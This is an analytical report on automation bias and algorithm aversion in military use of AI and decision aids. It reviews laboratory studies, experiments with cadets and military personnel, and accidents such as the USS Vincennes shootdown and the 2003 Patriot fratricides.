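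Some of the Air Force's tools for battle managers analyse information, such as software that identifies an object, while others, such as software that drafts courses of action, do much of the selecting. A battle manager who has not worked through the problem has little to compare the draft with. The finding means that trials in which the drafting software works as intended will overstate its value. The Air Force need not avoid such tools, though, since failures may be rare enough for the routine gains to outweigh them.

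### Why people reject good advice

Disuse attracts less attention than disasters caused by following a machine, but it can waste much of a good system's value. Patton notes in a 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, that the human-machine pair is often less accurate than the machine alone because operators fail to recognise when the machine's recommendations are right.

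Seeing a machine make mistakes is one reason operators rely on it too little. In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues again asked participants to spot camouflaged soldiers in slides of Fort Sill, this time finding that they initially considered the automated detector trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, participants distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and reliance even when the detector did not deserve them. This kind of explanation changes how willing people are to use a machine in general, without telling them when to use it.

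Errors may be particularly damaging to trust because people can mistake their own errors for the machine's. If a detector is right on 90 per cent of slides and its user on 75 per cent, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on about 30 slides in 100. The detector will be right on roughly 22 or 23 of those and the user on 7 or 8. But a user who gets no feedback and trusts their own eyes will count all 30 as the detector's mistakes. The detector will then seem to be right only 70 per cent of the time, which is below the user's actual accuracy.

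Feedback doesn't always solve this. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who coined the term "algorithm aversion", let people watch a forecasting algorithm and then choose whether to tie a reward to its forecasts or a human's. Watching made people less likely to choose the algorithm, even when they had seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called "algorithm appreciation", in people who often preferred advice they believed came from an algorithm. Part of the difference may be that people start with high expectations of machines and lose them when they see an error, as Dzindolet's participants did.

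When several machines contribute to one result, people may also lose trust in the wrong machine. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 video-game players command a simulated naval force with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision, made up to seven decisions per game, and received a score at the end.

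Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify which decisions had caused it. They tended to blame one of the two advisers, and revised choices that had little to do with the failure. The sample is small and the players were not officers, but the structure resembles a headquarters where linked software tools feed into one plan and the outcome arrives later. Staff there may sharply lose trust in a tool that was working well.

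False alarms cause a different kind of disuse. People who receive many false alerts respond more slowly to the next alert, or ignore it, even though it may be real. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students, who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses.

Designers face a dilemma because a more sensitive alarm catches more threats but also raises more false alerts. Suppose 1,000 aircraft include 10 hostile ones. A sensitive alarm flags all 10, along with 90 harmless aircraft, so only one alert in ten is real. A stricter alarm flags 8 hostile aircraft and 12 harmless ones. Suppose also that operators, tired of false alerts, respond to half of the alerts from the sensitive alarm and 90 per cent of those from the stricter one. They will then respond to 5 hostile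 aircraft with the sensitive alarm and about 7 with the stricter one. The response rates are invented, but they show how operators can respond to fewer threats when using an alarm that detects more of them.

People may also reject automation because they think they can do better themselves. Lee and Moray studied this in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could run the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic control. Participants tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to take over when the reverse was true. An operator who loses some trust in a system may therefore keep using it if their confidence in themselves is lower still. An operator who trusts a system a great deal may leave it switched off because they overrate their own skill.

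Patton tested whether task difficulty changes this pattern. In a warehouse management experiment, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used automation more, but making the task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor how much they used automation. In the next experiment, participants detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. A further experiment with the ship task found that perceived workload, along with changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence, influenced how much people used automation.

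The rule that people choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust is incomplete, because the choice also depends on how hard-pressed they feel. An experiment may miss this if its "hard" version doesn't feel much harder than the easy one. A military unit's reliance on a system during a calm exercise may therefore not carry over to a busy day, even if nobody's opinion of the system has changed.

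### Why curing one error can leave the other

An operator can trust the same machine too much and too little within the same hour, so training people towards a middle level of trust may not correct both errors. The operator may ignore its alerts because many of them are false, yet assume that all is well whenever it is silent, stop looking for threats, and so miss some. Reducing false alarms would help with the ignored alerts, but could make the operator watch even less.

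Skitka's students estimated that the aid gave the right instruction about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. By that measure they undertrusted it, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Correcting their estimate might have led them to check less, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (One sentence in Skitka's report states the opposite, but its correlations run this way.) We can't tell from a correlation, though, whether a corrected belief would have changed their behaviour.

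General suspicion can also cause errors. Operator A in the friend-or-foe example followed 76 of 80 right labels and 14 of 20 wrong ones, making 82 correct decisions out of 100. A lecture on automation bias would not teach this operator which labels to doubt. If it led them to reject, at random, a fifth of the labels they would previously have followed, commission errors would fall from 14 to about 11, but correct decisions would fall from 82 to about 70.

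A remedy that reduces one kind of overreliance can fail to reduce the other. In Skitka's next experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Those who had learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce omission errors. Neither having a partner nor seeing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error, although the partners also had multiplication problems to solve.

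A plausible explanation is that a wrong instruction at least gives the student a cue to check. When the aid gives no instruction, there is no cue, and the student has to keep looking at the gauges throughout the flight. Even a student who accepts this in principle still has to attend to the joystick.

The effects of misses and false alarms are not fully separate, though. Dixon and colleagues found that misses seemed to affect only how much people relied on an aid when it was silent, while false alarms reduced both that reliance and their response to alerts. Frequent false alarms may convince people that the whole system is poor. Fixing false alarms could therefore bring wider benefits than fixing misses, but neither would bring back the attention of an operator who has moved on to other work.

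Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer aids in health care and other settings, object to the word "over-reliance" because it can suggest a misleading diagnosis. People tend to respond to apparent over-reliance with training or new procedures, which don't address all of its causes. The word "distrust" can mislead in the same way. If operators reject a tool because most of its alerts are false, trying to build their trust would treat a sensible reaction as a prejudice.

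### Language-model assistants and the effect of a time limit

Unlike older aids, language-model assistants give a fluent explanation with each answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with a total of 1,372 participants, who worked on seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

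Shaw and Nave's main experiment gave 238 participants an optional chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 121 participants no help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments, participants followed wrong answers 73 per cent of the time when they consulted the chatbot. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a machine's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

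That name may be too strong for some of these cases. Participants without the chatbot got only 46 per cent of the problems right, so some who adopted its wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy to 32 per cent among participants with access, on problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, is better evidence of harm. They got 71 per cent right where it was set to be correct. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than the unaided group, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In this study, people who reported more trust in AI did follow more of its wrong answers.

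The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem. Gupta (2026) cites the result in a student newspaper opinion piece on military AI, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, writing that the odds of a user giving in to a wrong answer, as opposed to overruling it, were about three times as high under the limit. Shaw and Nave do report an odds ratio of 3.19, but participants followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent).

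The odds ratio compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then found the right one. It leaves out those who rejected it but still got the problem wrong. In the pooled data from all the experiments, successful corrections fell from about 18 to 6 per cent of cases with a wrong answer under time pressure, while failed rejections rose from about 6 to 14 per cent. The share who followed the wrong answer rose only from about 76 to 80 per cent, so nearly all of the tripling in the odds comes from the fall in successful corrections. The confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

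This danger differs from the one Gupta describes, and is arguably worse for a commander who counts on human review. People with 30 seconds rejected the machine about as often as before, but they could no longer find a better answer. They also followed fewer of its right answers, 67 per cent compared with 80 per cent, though some of that drop may come from people who ran out of time. A log of how often operators overrule a targeting aid would not reveal the problem, because a hurried override looks the same as a well-founded one until someone learns the correct answer.

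Yet time pressure also makes a good assistant more valuable. Under the time limit, participants who used the chatbot on at least two problems got 71 per cent right when it was correct and 12 per cent when it was wrong, while people working without it got 33 per cent. On those figures, chatbot users would do better than people working alone if the chatbot was right more than about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent without the limit. The calculation is rough, because people who chose to use the chatbot may differ from those who didn't. It suggests that people in a hurry have good reason to defer to a decent machine, which makes it hard to blame them when the machine is wrong.

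In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid one group of participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This group still followed 58 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, but the group without payment or feedback followed 80 per cent. The paid group also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not merely more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused this, which matters because armed forces can raise the stakes more easily than they can tell an operator, minutes later, whether a label was right.

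## What experiments with military personnel found

Researchers have run only a few experiments on how military personnel respond to advice from AI, and the results seem inconsistent. West Point cadets were less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice from an algorithm. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from human analysts. In an Australian experiment, AI labels on a battlefield scene did not significantly affect decisions to shoot. Much of the inconsistency comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Some recorded whether people changed a right or wrong judgement, while others asked whether people would approve a strike or how much they trusted a machine.

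### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Both groups had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and in harder rounds one of the three features could be completely hidden.

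After giving a first answer, respondents usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. In about one round in nine, respondents received no advice and their first answer stood.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could check the advice against the picture. They report that cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These rates look low partly because the denominators seem to include trials in which the advice was right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 such trials for cadets, close to the 516 reported. If the advice was wrong in half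 of the trials, the error rates when the advice was wrong would be twice as high.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| The same, as a share of trials with right advice (estimate) | about 89% | about 90% |

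The estimates for wrong advice agree well with the researchers' own regression, which used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. It predicts errors in 8.3 per cent of such trials for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets made these errors less than half as often as civilians by either measure, but the 3.9 per cent figure is only about half the chance that a cadet would follow a wrong recommendation.

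The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets rejected right advice as often as civilians did, and that both groups did so far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But it is hard to believe that either group rejected nine tenths of the good advice it received. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right, who agreed with the adviser and had no reason to switch. (Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but this would have left about half as many trials as they report.)

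If so, the nearly identical rates don't show that the groups were equally averse. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets would have kept a wrong answer in about 12 of every 100 trials with right advice, and civilians in about 38. The true figures may be quite different, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, cadets may have handled both right and wrong advice better than civilians.

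The civilians' low scores also make it doubtful that some of their errors should be called "automation bias". Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to an algorithm, particularly one that has supposedly been tested extensively. However, the cadets' advantage persisted in a regression that adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task probably doesn't fully explain it.

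The design could not detect omission errors, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise and no round contained a threat that the system failed to announce.

### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain why cadets made fewer errors, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI. About 14 per cent answered both of the survey's quiz questions on AI correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the earlier survey that the civilians came from. Cadets were also more likely than civilians to find AI exciting, but they tended to disagree that it is more accurate than people, whereas civilians tended to agree.

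But neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted errors in the regression. If teaching about AI protected the cadets, those with more AI background should have made fewer errors. However, a sample of this size could have missed a modest effect.

The groups differed in other ways that could have affected the results. The cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited by the course director completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and these volunteers may have been more conscientious than the rest. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is right,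 but people's willingness to accept an algorithm's advice may still have changed. Testing students at civilian American universities in the same year as the cadets would have removed much of this doubt.

The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further than the evidence, since the researchers did not train anyone. In the article, Horowitz said more cautiously that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

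The same article reported that cadets paid attention to the tool's own confidence indicators, but the tool had none. The experiment's "high-confidence" and "low-confidence" conditions described how well tested the adviser was. A high-confidence adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and a low-confidence one was still undergoing both. Unlike a confidence report, this description did not depend on the picture, so it did not help respondents work out which recommendations to doubt.

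Cadets did respond to these descriptions, switching their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing. The two rates were almost the same for civilians. (Both groups' overall switching rates in the paper's summary table are about twice those in its discussion of these conditions, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why.) Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not have helped anyone in this experiment, because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The researchers call the cadets better calibrated, though their results show only that cadets responded to a good reason for trust that was false in this experiment.

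### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would do neither.

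The researchers scored respondents from 0 to 1 on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The chance that someone would switch answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent at the top. That looks like the predicted curve, but the evidence for its upper end is weak. By the published regression coefficients, 16 per cent is the prediction for a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent at the bottom. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so few people were in the range where reliance is supposed to become appropriate.

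It is also unclear where the cadets fall on this curve. Kahn and colleagues place them further along it than the civilians, on the way to good calibration. That account fits the raw averages, in which switching peaked near a score of 0.22, below the cadets' average of 0.41. But in the regression, the peak is at about 0.42, close to the cadets' average. The comparison is approximate because the two papers weight the parts of the score differently, but the curve does not convincingly explain why the cadets did well.

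A larger difficulty is that Horowitz and Kahn's main outcome is whether people switched, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Someone who knows a lot about AI and seldom switches may be judging the advice well or just being stubborn. An appendix analysis of respondents who had done badly in practice comes closer to measuring judgement. Among those with little AI background, about half of the scored switches were from a wrong answer to a right one, and the share rose to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is encouraging, although it's hard to see how knowing about machine learning helps someone recognise a wing tip. People who know more about AI may have looked at the pictures more carefully.

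If the curve is real, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more before they learned to judge it. The survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not follow anyone through a course, so it can't confirm this.

### Approving strikes on a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross report two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel did a task closer to the decisions that worry critics of military AI. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and compared how participants responded to information from the AI and from human intelligence officers.

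*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises an experiment by Shereshevsky's team in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from people than from AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical writers often assume, without testing it, that commanders will approve whatever an AI recommends. His team found no evidence of automation bias, although he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

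None of the published summaries mentions a correct answer for any of the strikes. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the question as whether participants would defer more to AI or to human intelligence. A reader's notes under security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) list the outcomes as strike approval and participants' certainty. If the researchers recorded nothing else, their results can show whose recommendations participants approved, but not whether anyone's trust matched the system's accuracy.

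A finding of "no evidence of automation bias" therefore doesn't rule out over-reliance on the AI. Suppose that half of the strikes proposed by each source deserved approval, and that participants approved 80 per cent of those from human analysts and 70 per cent of those from the AI. The researchers would find algorithm aversion, even though participants approved far too many strikes from both sources. If the analysts were more reliable than the AI, however, preferring their proposals would be good judgement rather than aversion.

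The effect of the extra information is similarly hard to evaluate. Participants in the second experiment saw three points of source data behind each recommendation, according to the same reader's notes. The study's abstract, reproduced by Schneier, reports that explanatory features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Greater willingness to approve AI-recommended strikes would be an improvement only if the strikes were justified. Source data might also persuade people to accept a bad recommendation by making it look well supported.

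The reader's notes also list vengefulness towards the adversary, conservative politics and being male among the factors associated with higher approval. Participants' approval therefore depended on their feelings about the war as well as their opinion of the machine, which is another reason not to treat approval as a measure of trust in AI.

### Officers' stated trust

Senior officers decide which systems units adopt and how much freedom to give them, so their opinions matter even if they never operate the systems. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, using a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. He randomly varied nine features across the scenarios, including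 the system's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it, to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

The number of civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Going from the lowest level to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Raising precision from moderate to the maximum increased trust by 0.11. Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, and less when it was fully autonomous than when people kept some control. They found full autonomy even less acceptable when the AI was used for strikes. Whether adversaries or allies had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

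*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) concluded that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming, but their ratings were slightly more favorable than that suggests. The average for most features was about 0.6 to 0.7, or 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5. It fell below the midpoint when civilian deaths were highest.

Officers trusted precise systems more than imprecise ones, but Lushenko told them the system's precision and how many people it would kill before asking for their rating. An operator has to decide without knowing the outcome. The survey therefore shows which kinds of system officers would like to have, but gives little evidence of whether they would notice when a system they liked was wrong. Lushenko presents his findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes Army forces using a new technology against an enemy, with no AI advising leaders on strategy.

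### Labels on a battlefield scene

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports a 2024 experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, which recorded decisions instead of opinions. Participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some had vision AI, software that detects and tracks objects on a screen and labels them as, for example, a person or a vehicle, and others did not. The system was Athena AI, a commercial product, and Australian Defence Force Academy experts helped design the scenes.

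The labels had no significant effect in fairly simple situations where people were confident in what they saw themselves. The researchers conclude that some of the ethical worry and some of the optimism about vision AI may be premature. In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, they add that people may not always give weight to information from such a tool, although most researchers assume they do.

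Failing to detect an effect from the labels doesn't establish that they have none, because an experiment can easily miss a small effect. The same result would be expected if participants didn't need help, since a label reading "vehicle" adds little for someone who can plainly see a truck. The labels would matter more on a blurred thermal image at night, where the person might be unable to tell when the software had made a mistake.

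### Why the results seem to disagree

| Study | Participants | What they decided | Known right answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Whether to change an aircraft identification | Yes | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | The same | Yes, but the main outcome is switching | Switching rose and then fell with AI background |
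| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a strike | None mentioned | Less approval when the AI was the source, until participants saw more detail |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | How far to trust a described system | No | More trust in precise, supervised systems that killed fewer civilians |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | People in simulated battlefield scenes | Whether to shoot | Not the reported outcome | No significant effect of AI labels in simple scenes |

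Most of these results are compatible. The same person can be good at resisting wrong advice about an aircraft, prefer a human analyst's advice on a strike, and report moderate trust in AI on a survey. The results disagree most clearly on whether it matters that advice comes from a machine. Cadets switched about as often after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1 per cent), but the source mattered a great deal to the Israeli participants, at least at first.

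One explanation is that people judge advice by its source when they have nothing else to judge it by. Cadets could look at the aircraft, and the Australian participants could see the scene and seem to have relied on their own eyes. The Israeli participants could not inspect the target, and the difference in how they treated intelligence from AI and from humans disappeared when they received more information. No study has tested this explanation directly. Another possible explanation is that the stakes differed. Misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft harms nobody, while the Israeli participants had to imagine civilian deaths, and the gap between AI and human sources was larger when they had to imagine more deaths.

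If the explanation is right, giving people a way to check advice would help them judge it on its merits. They also need the time and attention to check. Skitka's students had accurate gauges but also had a tracking task to do, and they followed most of their aid's wrong instructions.

### From a short survey to combat

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each cadet received AI advice in only four or five rounds, which is too little time to get used to a machine. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. An officer reviewing the AI's targets would see 1,500 in a month. Someone who doubts the first recommendation may check the thousandth less closely, especially if those in between seemed fine. Surveys like these can't measure this change, which matters because press reports from recent wars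 describe operators approving targets within seconds.

The accuracy of the advice is an even bigger problem, because an aid that is wrong half the time is useless for a two-way choice, and no armed force would knowingly field one. In the experiment, a cadet who identifies 77 per cent of aircraft correctly without help would make 77 correct decisions out of 100 by always keeping the first answer, and 50 by always following the advice. With an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, following the advice would give 95. Always keeping the first answer, which looks like good calibration in the experiment, would then mean 18 fewer correct decisions per hundred in the field. The study doesn't show whether cadets would adapt to a better aid. Participants in Scielzo and Lin's simulator adjusted to a system's accuracy, but they had feedback after every decision.

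Combat also makes people do several things at once, which in the older cockpit experiments made them much worse at catching an automated system's failures. The military surveys gave people a single task, so their error rates may be closer to operators' best than to what is typical. Horowitz and Kahn found about 3.5 percentage points more switching in the harder rounds, but those rounds always came after the easier ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of a shorter time limit and a worse picture from tiredness or boredom.

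Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. Those stresses could make people trust machines more or less. He cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, which suggests that danger can make people want a human in charge. But a tired officer with a queue of targets might accept whatever the screen shows. Planners therefore can't assume that real operators will be more trusting than survey respondents, or less.

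The responses also had no consequences. The strikes were hypothetical, and cadets earned course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Participants who know that researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than they would on an ordinary shift, or give the answer they think a responsible officer should give. This could exaggerate aversion to AI in a strike scenario, because distrusting the machine sounds responsible.

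In a real unit, individuals may not have much choice about how far to trust a system. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation's decision would then cause the resulting errors, and testing individual operators for automation bias would not detect them. The researchers suggest experiments with teams, and with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services.

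Differences between conditions in an experiment are more likely to carry over to combat than the error rates themselves. If showing source data changes how Israeli personnel respond to an AI, it may well do so in a headquarters too, provided people have time to read the data. To find out how often operators would catch a wrong recommendation, researchers would have to watch trained crews work full shifts with other tasks to do. The crews would need an aid that is usually right and whose few errors the researchers know about. The Air Force's DASH exercises, which already pair battle managers with software in simulated fights, would be a good place to start.

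## What accidents and wartime use show

Accident investigators can reconstruct what trained crews did in real danger, which no survey can. But because they start from a disaster, they seldom learn how often people catch a machine's errors. If a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators find one error whether the crew had avoided 99 similar mistakes or none. A single case can still show whether the machine was right, what the operators could see, how long they had and what their commanders had told them to do.

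### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with missile control. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial airway and transmitting a civilian code, but that crew members had told Captain Will Rogers it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. This is nearly the reverse of misplaced trust in a computer, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of it.

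The F-14 identification came from a brief military code, probably sent by another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, where the airliner had just taken off. The operator had apparently left the code reader pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on. Fogarty's team concluded that crew members unconsciously fitted later readings to their belief that they faced a fighter, a process the team called "scenario fulfillment".

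The displays made this easier because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. The crew had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended work on the screens so that captains could pick out the crucial information.

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. He also had reason to fear waiting too long, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* the year before, killing 37 sailors. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the aircraft Rogers fired on was not a threat, so a sound judgement was possible, at least for someone who wasn't in a gun battle.

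The crew were biased towards their own account of events rather than towards the machine, so "automation bias" is the wrong name for this error. They would have done better to trust the radar track more.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

In 2003, crews of the Army's Patriot air defence missile made the error that people wrongly attribute to the crew of the *Vincennes*. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two accidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

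The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were broad, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic.

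The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused more on generic threats than on conditions in Iraq or false alarms. The ministry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire. Waiting would have been an easy check in that case, but it could be fatal if the missile is real.

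Knowing how likely the threat was would have helped the crew. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force did not fly combat missions during the invasion, so an anti-radiation missile alert was far more likely to be false than a ballistic missile alert. A crew could reasonably have trusted the system against ballistic missiles and doubted it here, which is the specificity that Lee and See describe, but nobody had trained this crew to make the distinction.

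The F/A-18 case left even less room for human judgement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system was in automatic mode, had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and fired when the crew brought the launchers to readiness. On this account, the people involved had already committed themselves to acting on the system's classification by leaving it in automatic mode, and did not accept a recommendation at the moment of firing.

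In a 2005 summary of its Patriot review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor performance of the identification equipment, weak links between batteries, and an operating approach built for heavy missile attacks. That largely automatic approach suited Iraq badly, because Patriot crews there engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen. Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft, which is a tiny proportion of the sorties but one for every four or five enemy missiles they engaged.

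The published findings point to bad data, command policy and time pressure as well as over-reliance. No published record gives the number of false targets the crews held their fire against, so we can't tell how inclined they were to obey the system. The Army's main problem was the classification software if crews ignored dozens of false targets, but the training if they ignored hardly any.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown's CSET, compares Patriot with Aegis. The Army tended to treat the Patriot system's judgement as the default, while the Navy expected Aegis crews to understand their system in detail and decide how much to let it do in each situation. The comparison suggests that an organisation's doctrine can create automation bias regardless of the traits of individual operators. But it isn't a controlled test, since the two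 systems faced different threats and traffic. Close human control also did not prevent an Aegis crew from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Automation can also deserve nearly complete trust. Since 2014, many of the Air Force's F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control. It has saved at least ten pilots, including some who had passed out under high acceleration.

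Engineers avoided much of the false-alarm problem by designing the system to wait until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, so that it would rarely interrupt a pilot flying low on purpose. The pilot can also override it.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports an Air Force research team's first year of interviews with F-16 pilots after the system entered service. Pilots generally trusted the system, and its reliable performance, including the saves, strengthened that trust. They stayed somewhat sceptical and tended to attribute faults to hardware. They also said that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which matters because an embarrassed pilot might have preferred to switch the system off.

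This looks like calibrated trust, although interviews measure attitudes rather than reliance. The researchers thought that a cue on the pilot's display, which shows when the system is close to acting, could change how people fly. A pilot who uses the cue to judge how low it is safe to go is relying on a last-resort system during normal flying.

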